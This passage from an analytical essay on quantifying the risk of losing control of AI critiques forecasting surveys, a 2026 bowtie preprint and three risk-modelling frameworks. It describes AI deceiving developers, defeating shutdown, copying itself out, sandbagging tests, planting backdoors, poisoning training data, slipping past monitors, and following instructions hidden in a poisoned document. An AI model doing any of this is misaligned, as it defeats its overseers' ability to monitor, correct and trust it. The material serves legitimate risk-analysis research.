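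When he entered low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Drawing the values at random gave a narrower range, but he warned that this missed some of the correlations between them. The same problem arose in the preprint, which cited his report five years later.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10%. The report does not give new probabilities for the steps, but raising each of the first five by just a seventh of its value would take the product from 5% to 10%.

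Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the layout itself. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low. He preferred to list the things that must go right. If survival takes four separate successes, each 80% likely, the chance of disaster is 59%. Both layouts are legitimate, and a perfectly consistent person would get the same total from either, but the last two rows of the table show that people are not that consistent. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is well above the product of his steps. The superforecasters' overall estimate is five times the product of theirs, partly because typical answers to six separate questions need not multiply to the typical overall answer.

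The twelve reviewers' overall estimates have a median just under 3% and a mean of about 17%. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates used another model that multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps, and argued that means are misleading when inputs span orders of magnitude. His best estimate was 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That may be true, but the mean still matters for decisions. Someone who gives even odds to a world with a 0.2% risk and a world with a 30% risk faces about a 15% chance of catastrophe, even though the risk in neither world is close to 15%.

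### Specialists and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, a tournament tested whether argument could narrow these gaps. It paid 89 specialists in various global risks and 80 superforecasters both for accuracy and for persuading others. Few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The two groups differed most over AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when asked to suppose that AI reaches roughly human level or transforms the economy by 2070, so part of the disagreement was about how fast AI would advance.

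Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, thought the deadlock would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically. It made more sense if they were looking to confirm their existing views on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

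Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. About half of the specialists and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. The specialists' 3% therefore reflects the views of those who joined and stayed, and other AI researchers might have given quite a different figure.

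Wording can matter even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's companion survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds rather than percentages. Someone who thinks of a risk as "tiny" may write 1% on one form and one in a million on the other. One of the institute's staff expected a much weaker effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but nobody had measured it.

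Some of the short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% |
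| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This weakens the superforecasters' low extinction estimate to the extent that it assumed slow progress, and their own conditional forecast suggests it partly did. But the error bears mainly on Carlsmith's first step, whether powerful systems become feasible. A model's winning a mathematics medal is little evidence about whether people can keep control of it.

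The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Participants who did well on these questions did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks than other participants. Short-run accuracy therefore does not yet help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

A later project brought together 22 people from the two camps to find out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, so an average of the two would reflect the view of hardly any participant.

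### Different events, similar percentages

Newer surveys define their events more carefully, and the answers change with the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel surveyed in May and June. The experts put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the superforecasters gave 70%.

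A panel of 272 experts convened by MIT produced more alarming headlines that June. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. But the survey defined a catastrophe broadly enough to include a million deaths, $100 billion of losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so the two panels may disagree less than their percentages suggest.

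The most widely circulated figures are estimates of *p(doom)*, a term with no fixed definition. Some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several of these figures in September. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had given 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between 10% and 25%. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is more specific, putting the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

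Expert guesses can still be worth considering. But the studies of expert calibration found that specialists' ranges are usually too narrow, even in fields with plenty of data, and an analyst who uses guesses in a fault tree has to carry that uncertainty through to the final estimate.

### Six threats and seventeen barriers

The June 2026 preprint uses a *bowtie*, a diagram common in the oil and chemical industries. A fault tree on the left leads to the top event, and an event tree on the right leads from that event to its consequences. Here the top event is the loss of human control over advanced AI that can act strategically on its own. The analysts believed theirs was the first public assessment of this event to quantify every part of a bowtie.

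On the left are six threats, each with two or three barriers. The analysts multiplied the probability of each threat by the failure probabilities of its barriers, then added up the six results. They published all their inputs, so anyone can redo the calculation. These are the central values:

| Threat | Probability by 2070 | Barriers and their chance of failing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself explosively | 15% | Containment 60%, computing limits 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
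| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | Tests and audits 50%, international rules 55%, computing limits 40% | 2.0% |
| AI deceives its developers | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to change | 12% | Oversight protocols 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its shutdown mechanisms | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, spare kill switches 60%, computing limits 40% | 2.2% |
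| People turn an aligned AI into a weapon | 10% | Access control 45%, international rules 55% | 2.5% |
| **Total** | 89% | | 12.4% |

The total is slightly below the published 12.8% because some of the ranges around the central values extend further up than down.

The analysts treated the threats as mutually exclusive, which allowed them to add the probabilities. But an AI system might deceive its developers in order to gather resources and later defeat the shutdown mechanisms. These threats look more like stages of one accident than alternative causes of it, so the tree may count the same accident several times. The six threat probabilities also add up to 128% at the high ends of their ranges, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events.

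Two rows fit the diagram poorly for other reasons. One lists the failure of a shutdown mechanism as a threat, but the barriers against it, a hardware failsafe and spare kill switches, are shutdown mechanisms themselves. The other covers an aligned AI that someone uses as a weapon. That AI is doing what its user wants, so calling this a loss of human control stretches the definition, yet the row accounts for a fifth of the total.

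It contributes so much partly because the analysts listed only two barriers for it. Adding one more barrier to every threat, each with a 50% chance of failing, would have halved the total to 6.2% without any change in the actual risk. Carlsmith's warning about extra steps applies here too.

The tree's total is also lower because it includes barriers that do not exist yet. In their notes on computing limits, the analysts assume global enforcement, though they consider it unlikely. If neither those limits nor the international rules ever take effect, their failure probabilities become 1 and the total rises to 27%.

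### From quotation to failure probability

A table in the preprint's appendix gives the source of each number. The sources are sentences in reports about AI, and these rarely concern the quantity in question. In the Reactor Safety Study, the corresponding source for a pump would have been failure records from power stations.

The analysts start from an expert survey with a median extinction risk of 5% and write that this implies about 18% for power-seeking as a key route to extinction, but they show no calculation. It is also odd to work backward from the survey, because its respondents were estimating the final outcome, after every safeguard had succeeded or failed, and the fault tree needs the probability before any safeguard acts. The analysts similarly turn a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060 into a 15% chance of explosive self-improvement.

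The barriers have weaker support still:

| Input | What the analysts cite | What the cited figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment techniques fail, 45% | Carlsmith's 40% | The chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones |
| Training to accept correction fails, 60% | The same 40% | The same |
| Spare kill switches fail, 60% | A 65% attributed to Carlsmith for shutdown resistance | In his six steps, the chance that some systems do over $1 trillion of damage |
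| Containment fails, 60% | Role-play in which one person talks another into releasing an "AI" | Success on many occasions but not all, with no rate given |

Carlsmith's 40% concerns the state of a whole field decades from now. He did not estimate how often any particular safeguard fails. An analyst could reasonably consider the figure when judging alignment techniques, but it doesn't support an estimate precise to within ten percentage points either way.

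The analysts cite a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND as showing that monitoring detects about half of all deceptions, but concede in the next sentence that they have no direct quotation for their range. Judging by The Sociable's quotations from it, the report was about whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering, so it is unlikely to contain a detection rate for deceptive models.

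The analysts are open about much of this. They note that they had no direct quotation for 11 of the 17 barriers and inferred those values, and they describe all their estimates as subjective and highly uncertain. Their appendix lets outsiders trace every number, which the Lewis committee could not do with Rasmussen's. But it mainly shows that the analysts chose the numbers themselves. They would have been clearer if they had said so and left the citations as background reading.

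### The total under other assumptions

The analysts gave each input a low, a central and a high value. For most barriers the low and high values are ten percentage points either side of the centre. The same table gives very different totals depending on how one combines them:

| Assumption | Loss of control by 2070 |
|---|---|
| All inputs at their central values, barriers independent | 12.4% |
| All inputs low, barriers independent | 4.3% |
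| All inputs high, barriers independent | 30.1% |
| Central values, square-root rule | 21.5% |
| Central values, barriers fail together | 37.7% |

In the last row, every barrier against a threat fails whenever the most reliable one does. For deception, the probability that all the barriers fail rises from 13.5% (60% × 50% × 45%) to 45%, which raises deception's contribution from 2.7% to 9%. The square-root rule from the Reactor Safety Study gives a result between those for independence and full dependence. The rule is no more trustworthy here than it was in 1975, but it shows that even a halfway allowance for dependence adds nine percentage points, about six times the gap between the published median and the top of the published interval.

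These barriers are unlikely to be independent. An AI system capable enough to fool its monitors is also more likely to have come through alignment training still misaligned. Computing limits and international rules both depend on governments cooperating. The analysts listed independence as an assumption and acknowledged that they might have underestimated correlated failures. They did not calculate how much correlation would change the result, though they could have done so quickly from their own table.

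If the analysts had followed the Lewis committee and reported bounds, the table would support a probability between about 4% and 67%, with the upper figure coming from high inputs combined with barriers that fail together. These bounds assume that the list of threats is complete and the input ranges are right, and neither assumption is safe. For example, the analysts' range for the failure of alignment techniques is 35% to 55%, while Carlsmith's reviewers put the related third step anywhere from 0.1% to 80%. The analysts therefore effectively ruled out the views of reviewers with much lower or much higher estimates.

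### Why the interval is so narrow

The analysts calculated their interval by random sampling, as Rasmussen's team had, using 1,000 runs of their own model. Although the inputs were uncertain, 90% of the totals fell between 11.3% and 14.4%, which the analysts took as a sign that the model was consistent and its results robust.

The simulation produces a narrow range because it draws each of the 23 inputs independently, which makes their errors largely cancel. The Lewis committee warned about this in 1978. The chance that all 23 inputs fall below their medians at once is one in 8.4 million, so a simulation of 1,000 runs almost certainly won't come near the 4.3% or the 30.1% in the table above.

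The standard deviation of each threat's contribution is a little over 20% of its value. When six contributions vary independently, the standard deviation of their total is only about 9% of the total, which gives a 90% interval of roughly 11% to 15%, close to the published one. More runs would not widen this interval, and neither would the analysts' check of their spreadsheet against a second program, which could only catch arithmetic errors.

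The opposite assumption is that the inputs are all wrong in the same direction. If every input is at the 5th percentile of its range, the total is 6.4%, and if every input is at the 95th, the total is 23.5%. This interval is more than five times as wide as the published one, although the inputs and their ranges are the same.

The wide interval is probably closer to the truth, because the same few people chose all 23 values and relied on the same handful of reports. If Carlsmith's 40% was too low, the analysts overestimated the reliability of training to accept correction, and of alignment techniques in all three places where they appear in the tree.

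The analysts should have seen from their own sensitivity test that their 90% interval was too narrow. They set all six threat probabilities to their low values, then to their high values, and left the barriers unchanged. The total ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%, three times the width of the 90% interval, even though most of the inputs stayed fixed.

They also wrote that the barriers prevented loss of control in about 87% of the simulations. But each of the 1,000 runs produced a probability of loss of control, not an outcome in which an AI system did or did not escape. Nearly all of those probabilities were close to 13%, so the runs repeat one opinion with small variations.

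### A severity of 1.85 out of 10

The right side of the bowtie shows six consequences, each with its own barriers and a severity from 7 to 10. The analysts reported an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale, which they described as conditional on loss of control. They concluded that barriers such as emergency shutdown protocols would prevent about three-quarters of the harm even if people lost control.

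But their formula multiplies each consequence by the probability of losing control, so the 12.8% is already inside the 1.85. Without it, the calculation looks like this:

| Consequence | Chance that its barriers fail | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapses | 22.5% | 8 | 1.8 |
| Society and the economy break down | 27.5% | 7 | 1.9 |
| Populations run short of resources | 22.5% | 8 | 1.8 |
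| Non-human values become permanent | 39% | 9 | 3.5 |
| Humans are marginalised, disempowered or extinct | 22.8% | 10 | 2.3 |
| Failures cascade around the world | 27.5% | 10 | 2.8 |
| **Total** | 162% | | 14.1 |

The conditional severity is therefore about 14 on a scale with a maximum of 10. Multiplying it by 12.8% gives 1.8, close to the published figure. The score can exceed 10 because the consequences overlap and the formula counts each one in full. For example, a collapse of infrastructure would probably also break the economy and cause food shortages.

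A better conditional score would count only the worst consequence that occurs. That score averages about 7.9 if the six consequences are independent once control is lost. It averages about 3.8 if they coincide as much as their probabilities allow, because then none of the six occurs in most cases. Both averages are at least twice the reassuring 1.85, which is low mainly because the analysts expect people to keep control, and which is a poor measure of how well people would cope after losing it.

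This is the most serious mistake in the preprint because it might lead a government to put less effort into preventing loss of control, in the belief that emergency measures would stop most of the harm.

### Why agreement with the surveys is no check

The analysts found their 12.8% in line with earlier estimates. These included the philosopher Toby Ord's one in ten for a catastrophe from unaligned AI this century, Carlsmith's figure of more than 10%, survey medians of 5% to 10%, and a range of 10% to 80% from a report commissioned by the US State Department. These four sources had also supplied the inputs. If every expert on the list were wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the inputs would be wrong too, and the output would still match their estimates.

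The comparison was also easy to pass because the earlier estimates together run from 5% to 80%. Several of the recalculated totals above, including the 37.7%, would have fallen within that range.

The figures also describe different events. Ord and Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, which is only one possible result of losing control. The nearest counterpart in the preprint is the row for marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction, which has a probability of about 2.9% once the 12.8% is included. That is less than a third of Carlsmith's revised figure. The first four of his original steps, which end with a trillion dollars of damage, might be a fairer match for loss of control, and their product happens to be 13.5%. But he had abandoned those numbers as too low four years before the preprint.

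Rasmussen's team could compare some of its results with machines' operating records, which did not depend on the judgment of the people who drew the fault trees. The equivalent for the bowtie would be to measure how often one of its 17 barriers fails. To test monitoring, a developer could plant known deceptions in a model's work and count how many its monitors caught. If they caught 90%, then regardless of the survey results, the preprint's 50% failure rate for monitoring would be too high, at least for deceptions of that kind.

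## Rules that call for AI risk estimates and the frameworks offered to meet them

The June 2026 preprint was voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models now work under rules that call for assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk of losing control of AI systems.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for its signatories to do both systemic risk modelling (working out how a harm could come about) and systemic risk estimation (judging how likely and how severe it would be). In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues note that the Code does not define the "state of the art" methods it calls for, and that specialists have not agreed on what they are.

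California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to define and assess thresholds for "catastrophic risk" and to publish their assessments and safeguards. Jackson and colleagues summarize catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The dollar figure would help an analyst define a top event, and it is close to the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues set between Deviation and loss of control.

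Neither the Code nor SB 53 prescribes a method of calculation or a maximum probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites American aviation as an example of a concrete threshold. The US regulator limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Without such a limit, one AI developer could report a "moderate" risk and another a full probability distribution, and nobody could tell which had done enough.

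Companies' own thresholds do not fill the gap. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the thresholds that developers had set for cyberattacks. Most concerned what a model could do, and many relied on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few included numbers. For example, the start-up Magic set a threshold at the point where a model made certain attacks at least ten times cheaper for an expert. But the thresholds generally contained no probabilities. A capability is a source of risk, like the radioactive material in a reactor core, and an analyst still has to work out how it could harm anyone. Three groups have proposed ways to do that.

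### A workbook that reports risk in bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, gave up precision to cover more kinds of harm. They preferred "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their method is a spreadsheet, which was in early user testing when they described it.

Assessors begin with a taxonomy of hazards, so that they do not consider only the dangers they have already heard of. It has four main categories:

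- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge** covers dangerous subjects, such as cybersecurity or biology.
- **Affordances** are the system's tools, access and surroundings, such as an internet connection.
- **Impact domains** are where harm occurs, such as people's health or public infrastructure.

These categories branch through four further levels, down to individual hazards. The entries at the lowest levels are only examples, and assessors have to add hazards that fit the system under review.

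For each item, the assessors imagine raising it to its highest plausible level and holding everything else constant. For example, an agent that already plans well might become dangerous only once it has access to a company's servers. The assessors consider harm from competence (the system succeeds at something people do not want) and from incompetence (it fails at something they do want). Deeper versions of the assessment also examine pairs of items, because features that are harmless alone can be dangerous together.

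The assessors then trace a pathway from the system to the harm. The table shows one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples beside an invented one about loss of control:

| Stage | A poisoned document | An escaping agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system adds outside documents to its knowledge base | An agent writes code and can use a company's servers |
| First hazard | An attacker supplies a document with hidden instructions | The agent finds passwords that it should not have |
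| Intermediate step | The system stores the document | The agent copies itself to rented computers |
| Last hazard | The system follows the instructions and sends out private data | Staff cannot find all the copies |
| Harm | People lose their privacy | The copies disrupt public infrastructure |

Working forwards resembles event tree analysis, and working backwards from the harm resembles fault tree analysis. Doing both helps assessors find missing routes to harm. They can also consult a list of ways harm spreads between stages, such as when many organisations adopt the same faulty model.

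Each scenario receives one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. The highest likelihood level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers events rarer than one in a trillion. A fixed table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Bands avoid the false precision of the preprint's 12.8%, but they do not remove the uncertainty. If a pathway has three steps, and assessors know only that each has a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the probability of the whole pathway could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

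A report card shows the highest risk level found in each part of the taxonomy and the highest overall. A separate log records the assumptions and reasons. If the assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and use the highest estimate that remains.

Taking the maximum prevents a long list of trivial scenarios from hiding a serious one, but the report card then does not show the total risk. Thirty independent scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 200, have a 14% chance of producing at least one accident. That total belongs in the top likelihood band, even though each scenario alone belongs in a much lower one. Choosing the highest estimate pushes the result up and not adding the scenarios together pushes it down, so a reader cannot treat the final level as either an upper or a lower bound on the total.

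### From attack scenarios to a distribution of damage

Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, wanted results that a developer could compare with a numerical limit, such as the probability that AI-assisted cyberattacks do more than a given amount of damage in a year. Their method has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** The analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. Their lists for cybercrime allow 560 combinations, from which they keep a small representative set.
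2. **Break each scenario into parts.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. **Estimate a baseline.** Historical records and specialists supply values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. **Choose indicators.** These are mostly benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that show what a model can do.
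5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts consider a model that can just solve a particular benchmark task, and judge how often each stage of the attack would succeed with its help. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws values from the experts' ranges many times and produces a distribution of the yearly damage.

An invented example shows why each factor matters. Fifty criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for an annual total of $100 million. With AI, there are 60 groups, each makes 30 attempts, 18% succeed, and the average damage is $1.2 million. None of the four factors doubles, but together the changes almost quadruple the total to $389 million, an increase that a benchmark score alone would not have revealed.

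In the last step, the computer takes all the values for each run from the same expert, which is better than the preprint's method. Suppose an attack has four stages, and one expert gives each stage a 20% chance of success while another gives each 60%. If the computer mixed their answers at random, the attack's average chance of success would be 2.6%. Keeping each expert's answers together raises it to 6.6%, because the second expert's four high values then always occur together.

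Experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model, even with a structured procedure like the ones nuclear analysts use.

To test their reviewing process, Murray and colleagues planted errors in a ransomware scenario and sent it to a cybersecurity expert. They changed three of its twelve probabilities and rewrote the supporting reasons to match:

| Stage of the attack | Original estimate | Planted estimate | Expert's reaction |
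|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high"; suggested 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collect confidential files | 90% | 25% | Did not expect this to be a serious obstacle |

The expert's comments were closer to the original estimate in all three cases, and Murray and colleagues concluded that the process worked as planned, at least for cybersecurity. This is weak evidence because they tested only one person, who knew that the scenario might contain false values. They report his comments only on the three altered estimates, so it is unclear how often he would have objected to a genuine one. His broad agreement with the team also doesn't show that their opinions were accurate, and the team had marked the source material for all three original estimates as weak.

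A companion paper applies the method to several kinds of cyberattack, using the cybersecurity benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, the companion paper found that AI increased the risk across the attack types, in some cases by making attackers more capable and in others by letting them attack more often or bringing in less skilled people.

Murray and colleagues think the method could also work for loss of control, because such an accident has an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. They mention in passing that loss of control has no baseline, but this is a bigger difficulty than they suggest. Experts estimating ransomware risk start from data on decades of crimes committed without AI and adjust the numbers. For an AI system that escapes its developer, they would have no such data to adjust for any of the probabilities. Benchmarks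 would also help less, because the analyst needs to know what a model will try to do, and benchmarks measure only what it can do.

The method also makes no allowance for routes to an accident that analysts have missed. Analysts can add a "leak" term, a probability for causes outside the model, which serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Murray and colleagues accept that the leak term matters but set it to zero for simplicity. If the listed routes add up to a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the leak term should have been 1 in 100, the true risk is eleven times the estimate.

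They also acknowledge that if a model deliberately performs badly in tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*, every risk estimate that relies on those tests will be too low. They expect that this possibility would outweigh every other input if an analyst modeled it explicitly.

### Networks for causes that barriers share

A Bayesian network can represent that kind of shared cause, because arrows link each uncertain event, or node, to the nodes that it influences.

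Take two monitors that watch an AI agent. In this invented example, there is a 20% chance that the agent has learned to disguise its actions. If it has, each monitor misses 60% of dangerous actions, and if it has not, each misses 5%. Each monitor therefore misses 16% overall. An analyst who assumed independence would multiply 16% by 16% and conclude that both miss 2.6% of dangerous actions. The network gives 7.4%:

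0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.074

The network can also be used to update risk estimates after a failure. If the first monitor misses a dangerous action that testers planted, the probability that the agent disguises its actions rises from 20% to 75%, and the probability that the second monitor misses the same action rises from 16% to 46%. A conventional fault tree with fixed probabilities would leave the second monitor's figure unchanged.

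Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on cyber thresholds, propose using such networks to decide when a risk has become intolerable. Benchmark results, attack reports and expert opinion would feed into the nodes, and the final node would give the probability that a threshold had been crossed. Developers or regulators could link that probability to an action, such as a pause in deployment. They could also vary one input at a time to see which capability or defence mattered most.

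Jackson and colleagues' case study covers phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal information. Some data for their network exist. In one experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked on links in messages that an AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for traditional messages. But the network is only an illustration, and they acknowledge that nobody has a standard method for turning test results into the probabilities it needs. Their sample threshold also includes the phrase "rapid or dramatic shift", which is as vague as the company wording they criticise.

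The number of probabilities a node needs grows quickly with the number of causes and states. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. A node with four possible states and three causes, each also with four states, needs 192. A shortcut called a *noisy-OR gate* needs only one probability for each cause, or ten in the first example. But it assumes that the causes act independently, which brings back some of the problem the network was meant to solve.

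Standard networks also cannot contain loops. If an arrow runs from a model's behaviour to the developer's response, no arrow can run back from that response to the model's behaviour. To represent an agent that adapts to its safeguards, the analyst has to copy the network for each time period, which again multiplies the number of inputs.

### What the workshop left open

The 2026 workshop paper discusses the scenario and network methods in detail and describes the workbook as a foundation for both. People who developed each of the three helped write the paper, so the doubts it raises carry more weight than an outsider's would.

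Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, a language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. Estimating them all could add more uncertainty than it removes, which Jackson and colleagues treat as a reason to keep risk models small.

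The specialists also thought that many current totals may be only lower bounds, because analysts can model just a few of the possible scenarios. Cybersecurity analysts can check for gaps using MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of attackers' techniques, but there is no equivalent for loss of control.

Analysts can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the catastrophes in these AI models have not happened. Analysts can still test parts of a model, for example by comparing its predictions with a trial of how much AI helps novice hackers. They can also check whether small changes to the inputs alter its conclusions. This helps identify fragile models, but a model that passes can still be wrong.

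Because experts are scarce, some analysts have used language models in their place. Murray and colleagues gave a model five invented identities, such as a professional who tests companies' defences, and averaged the answers. Its estimates from two similar benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, and in an earlier test they resembled those of one of two groups of human experts. These results show consistency, but matching one human group is little evidence of accuracy because the two groups had disagreed.

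Several workshop participants were wary of using language models to estimate AI risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that measuring the danger of AI with the same kind of system is circular. The objection is stronger for loss of control, because a misaligned model would have a reason to give low estimates. Developers could reasonably use a language model to suggest missing scenarios, where a bad answer does little harm, but should not let it supply the probability that models like itself will deceive their overseers.

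### The argument over quantifying anyway

All three groups know that their inputs are poor and still want numbers. Murray and colleagues argue that the claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is very hard to disprove. But if a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage stays level, the analysts know they have made a mistake. With numbers, researchers can also see where experts disagree and which uncertain input matters most, so they can study that input first. Drawing the pathway exposes gaps in the evidence even before anyone enters a number.

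Sceptics can reply that this feedback exists only for events that happen often. Ransomware attacks keep providing new data, while an estimate for the Strict degree of loss of control might never be tested unless the disaster happened. Some of the workshop's participants also doubted that more detailed models were worth building with such sparse data, because the detail could give a false sense of accuracy. The Reactor Safety Study is another reason for caution, since politicians used its total as an assurance of safety despite the weaknesses behind it.

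The defenders of quantification have the better case for individual components of the risk, but not for the total. A developer gains by stating how often a monitor misses planted actions, because that figure can be proved wrong within days. An estimate of the chance that a future model will be disposed to escape can't be checked in the same way.

The workshop's participants hoped to reduce the problem by building several models and comparing them. If the models rank safeguards in the same order, that ranking may be sound even when the models' totals differ widely. The comparison works only if the models draw on different evidence. The preprint's results matched those of earlier surveys because it took its inputs from them, and models that used the same expert panel could agree for the same reason.

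### What each framework could support

For loss of control, the three frameworks suit different uses of a number:

| Framework | Comparing safeguards | Ranking scenarios | Meeting a threshold | Stating absolute risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banded workbook, Wisakanto and colleagues | Only if they differ greatly | Yes | Rough screening | No |
| Scenario models, Murray and colleagues | Yes, for steps that developers can test | Only among the chosen scenarios | No, for lack of a baseline | No |
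| Bayesian networks, Jackson and colleagues | Yes, including shared weaknesses | Limited | Only with an upper bound | No |

The workbook is the best of the three for deciding what to study first, because it covers the widest range of hazards and ranking needs only rough estimates. It is poorly suited to choosing between similar safeguards, because halving a risk usually leaves it in the same band.

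A developer could adapt a scenario model by replacing criminals and their attempts with agents and their tasks. The developer could then use red-team tests to find which safeguard to improve, assuming the agent tries to escape. A small Bayesian network would be better where safeguards share a weakness, provided the developer had tested those safeguards together.

Thresholds, which SB 53 asks developers to define, are harder. Jackson and colleagues argue in the workshop paper that setting or enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds, whereas lower bounds may be enough for setting priorities. A developer could obtain an upper bound by giving the unknown nodes of a network their worst values. In the example of the two monitors, assuming that the agent does disguise its actions raises the chance that both miss a dangerous one from 7.4% to 36%. The developer could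 defend that figure if the 60% miss rate came from realistic tests, but it would need other safeguards, such as restricted access, to reduce the risk to a level a regulator might accept.

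## Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 and METR's review

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes risk assessments that have much of the structure of a PRA but use words instead of probabilities. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has chapters on misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment chapter is the closest thing to a developer's own estimate of the risk of loss of control. Anthropic splits the total risk into terms and the terms into factors, and rates most of them with phrases such as "very unlikely".

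The chapter covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. The most capable were Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger model, identified only as Model 2, that Anthropic kept for internal use.

### Eight pathways and two other terms

Anthropic's concern is that a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, and so raise the risk of serious harm later. It lists eight ways this could happen:

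1. The model holds back effort across a wide range of safety research.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It plants back doors in code to help later misaligned models.
4. It poisons the training data of later models.
5. It copies itself to outside computers and runs there on its own.
6. It keeps running inside the company without permission.
7. It undermines research at other AI developers.
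8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Most people picture loss of control as a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems or keeps running in secret. The other pathways mostly make a later disaster more likely. That is a reasonable concern, but nobody could check afterwards whether the risk had increased, whereas engineers can check a reactor core for damage. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gave a rough scale for such increases. The company was most concerned with cases that would raise the probability of a global catastrophe by half or more, but it did not give the starting probability. That matters because an increase of half would add one percentage point to a 2% risk but ten points to a 20% risk.

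The August calculation starts with a sum:

Total expected harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through pathways not on the list + harm from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately

Anthropic then divides the harm through the eight pathways according to the kind of misalignment behind it. *Known* misalignment is any that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it affects such a wide range of situations that training or testing should reveal it, and *context-dependent* if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Each kind contributes a product of three factors:

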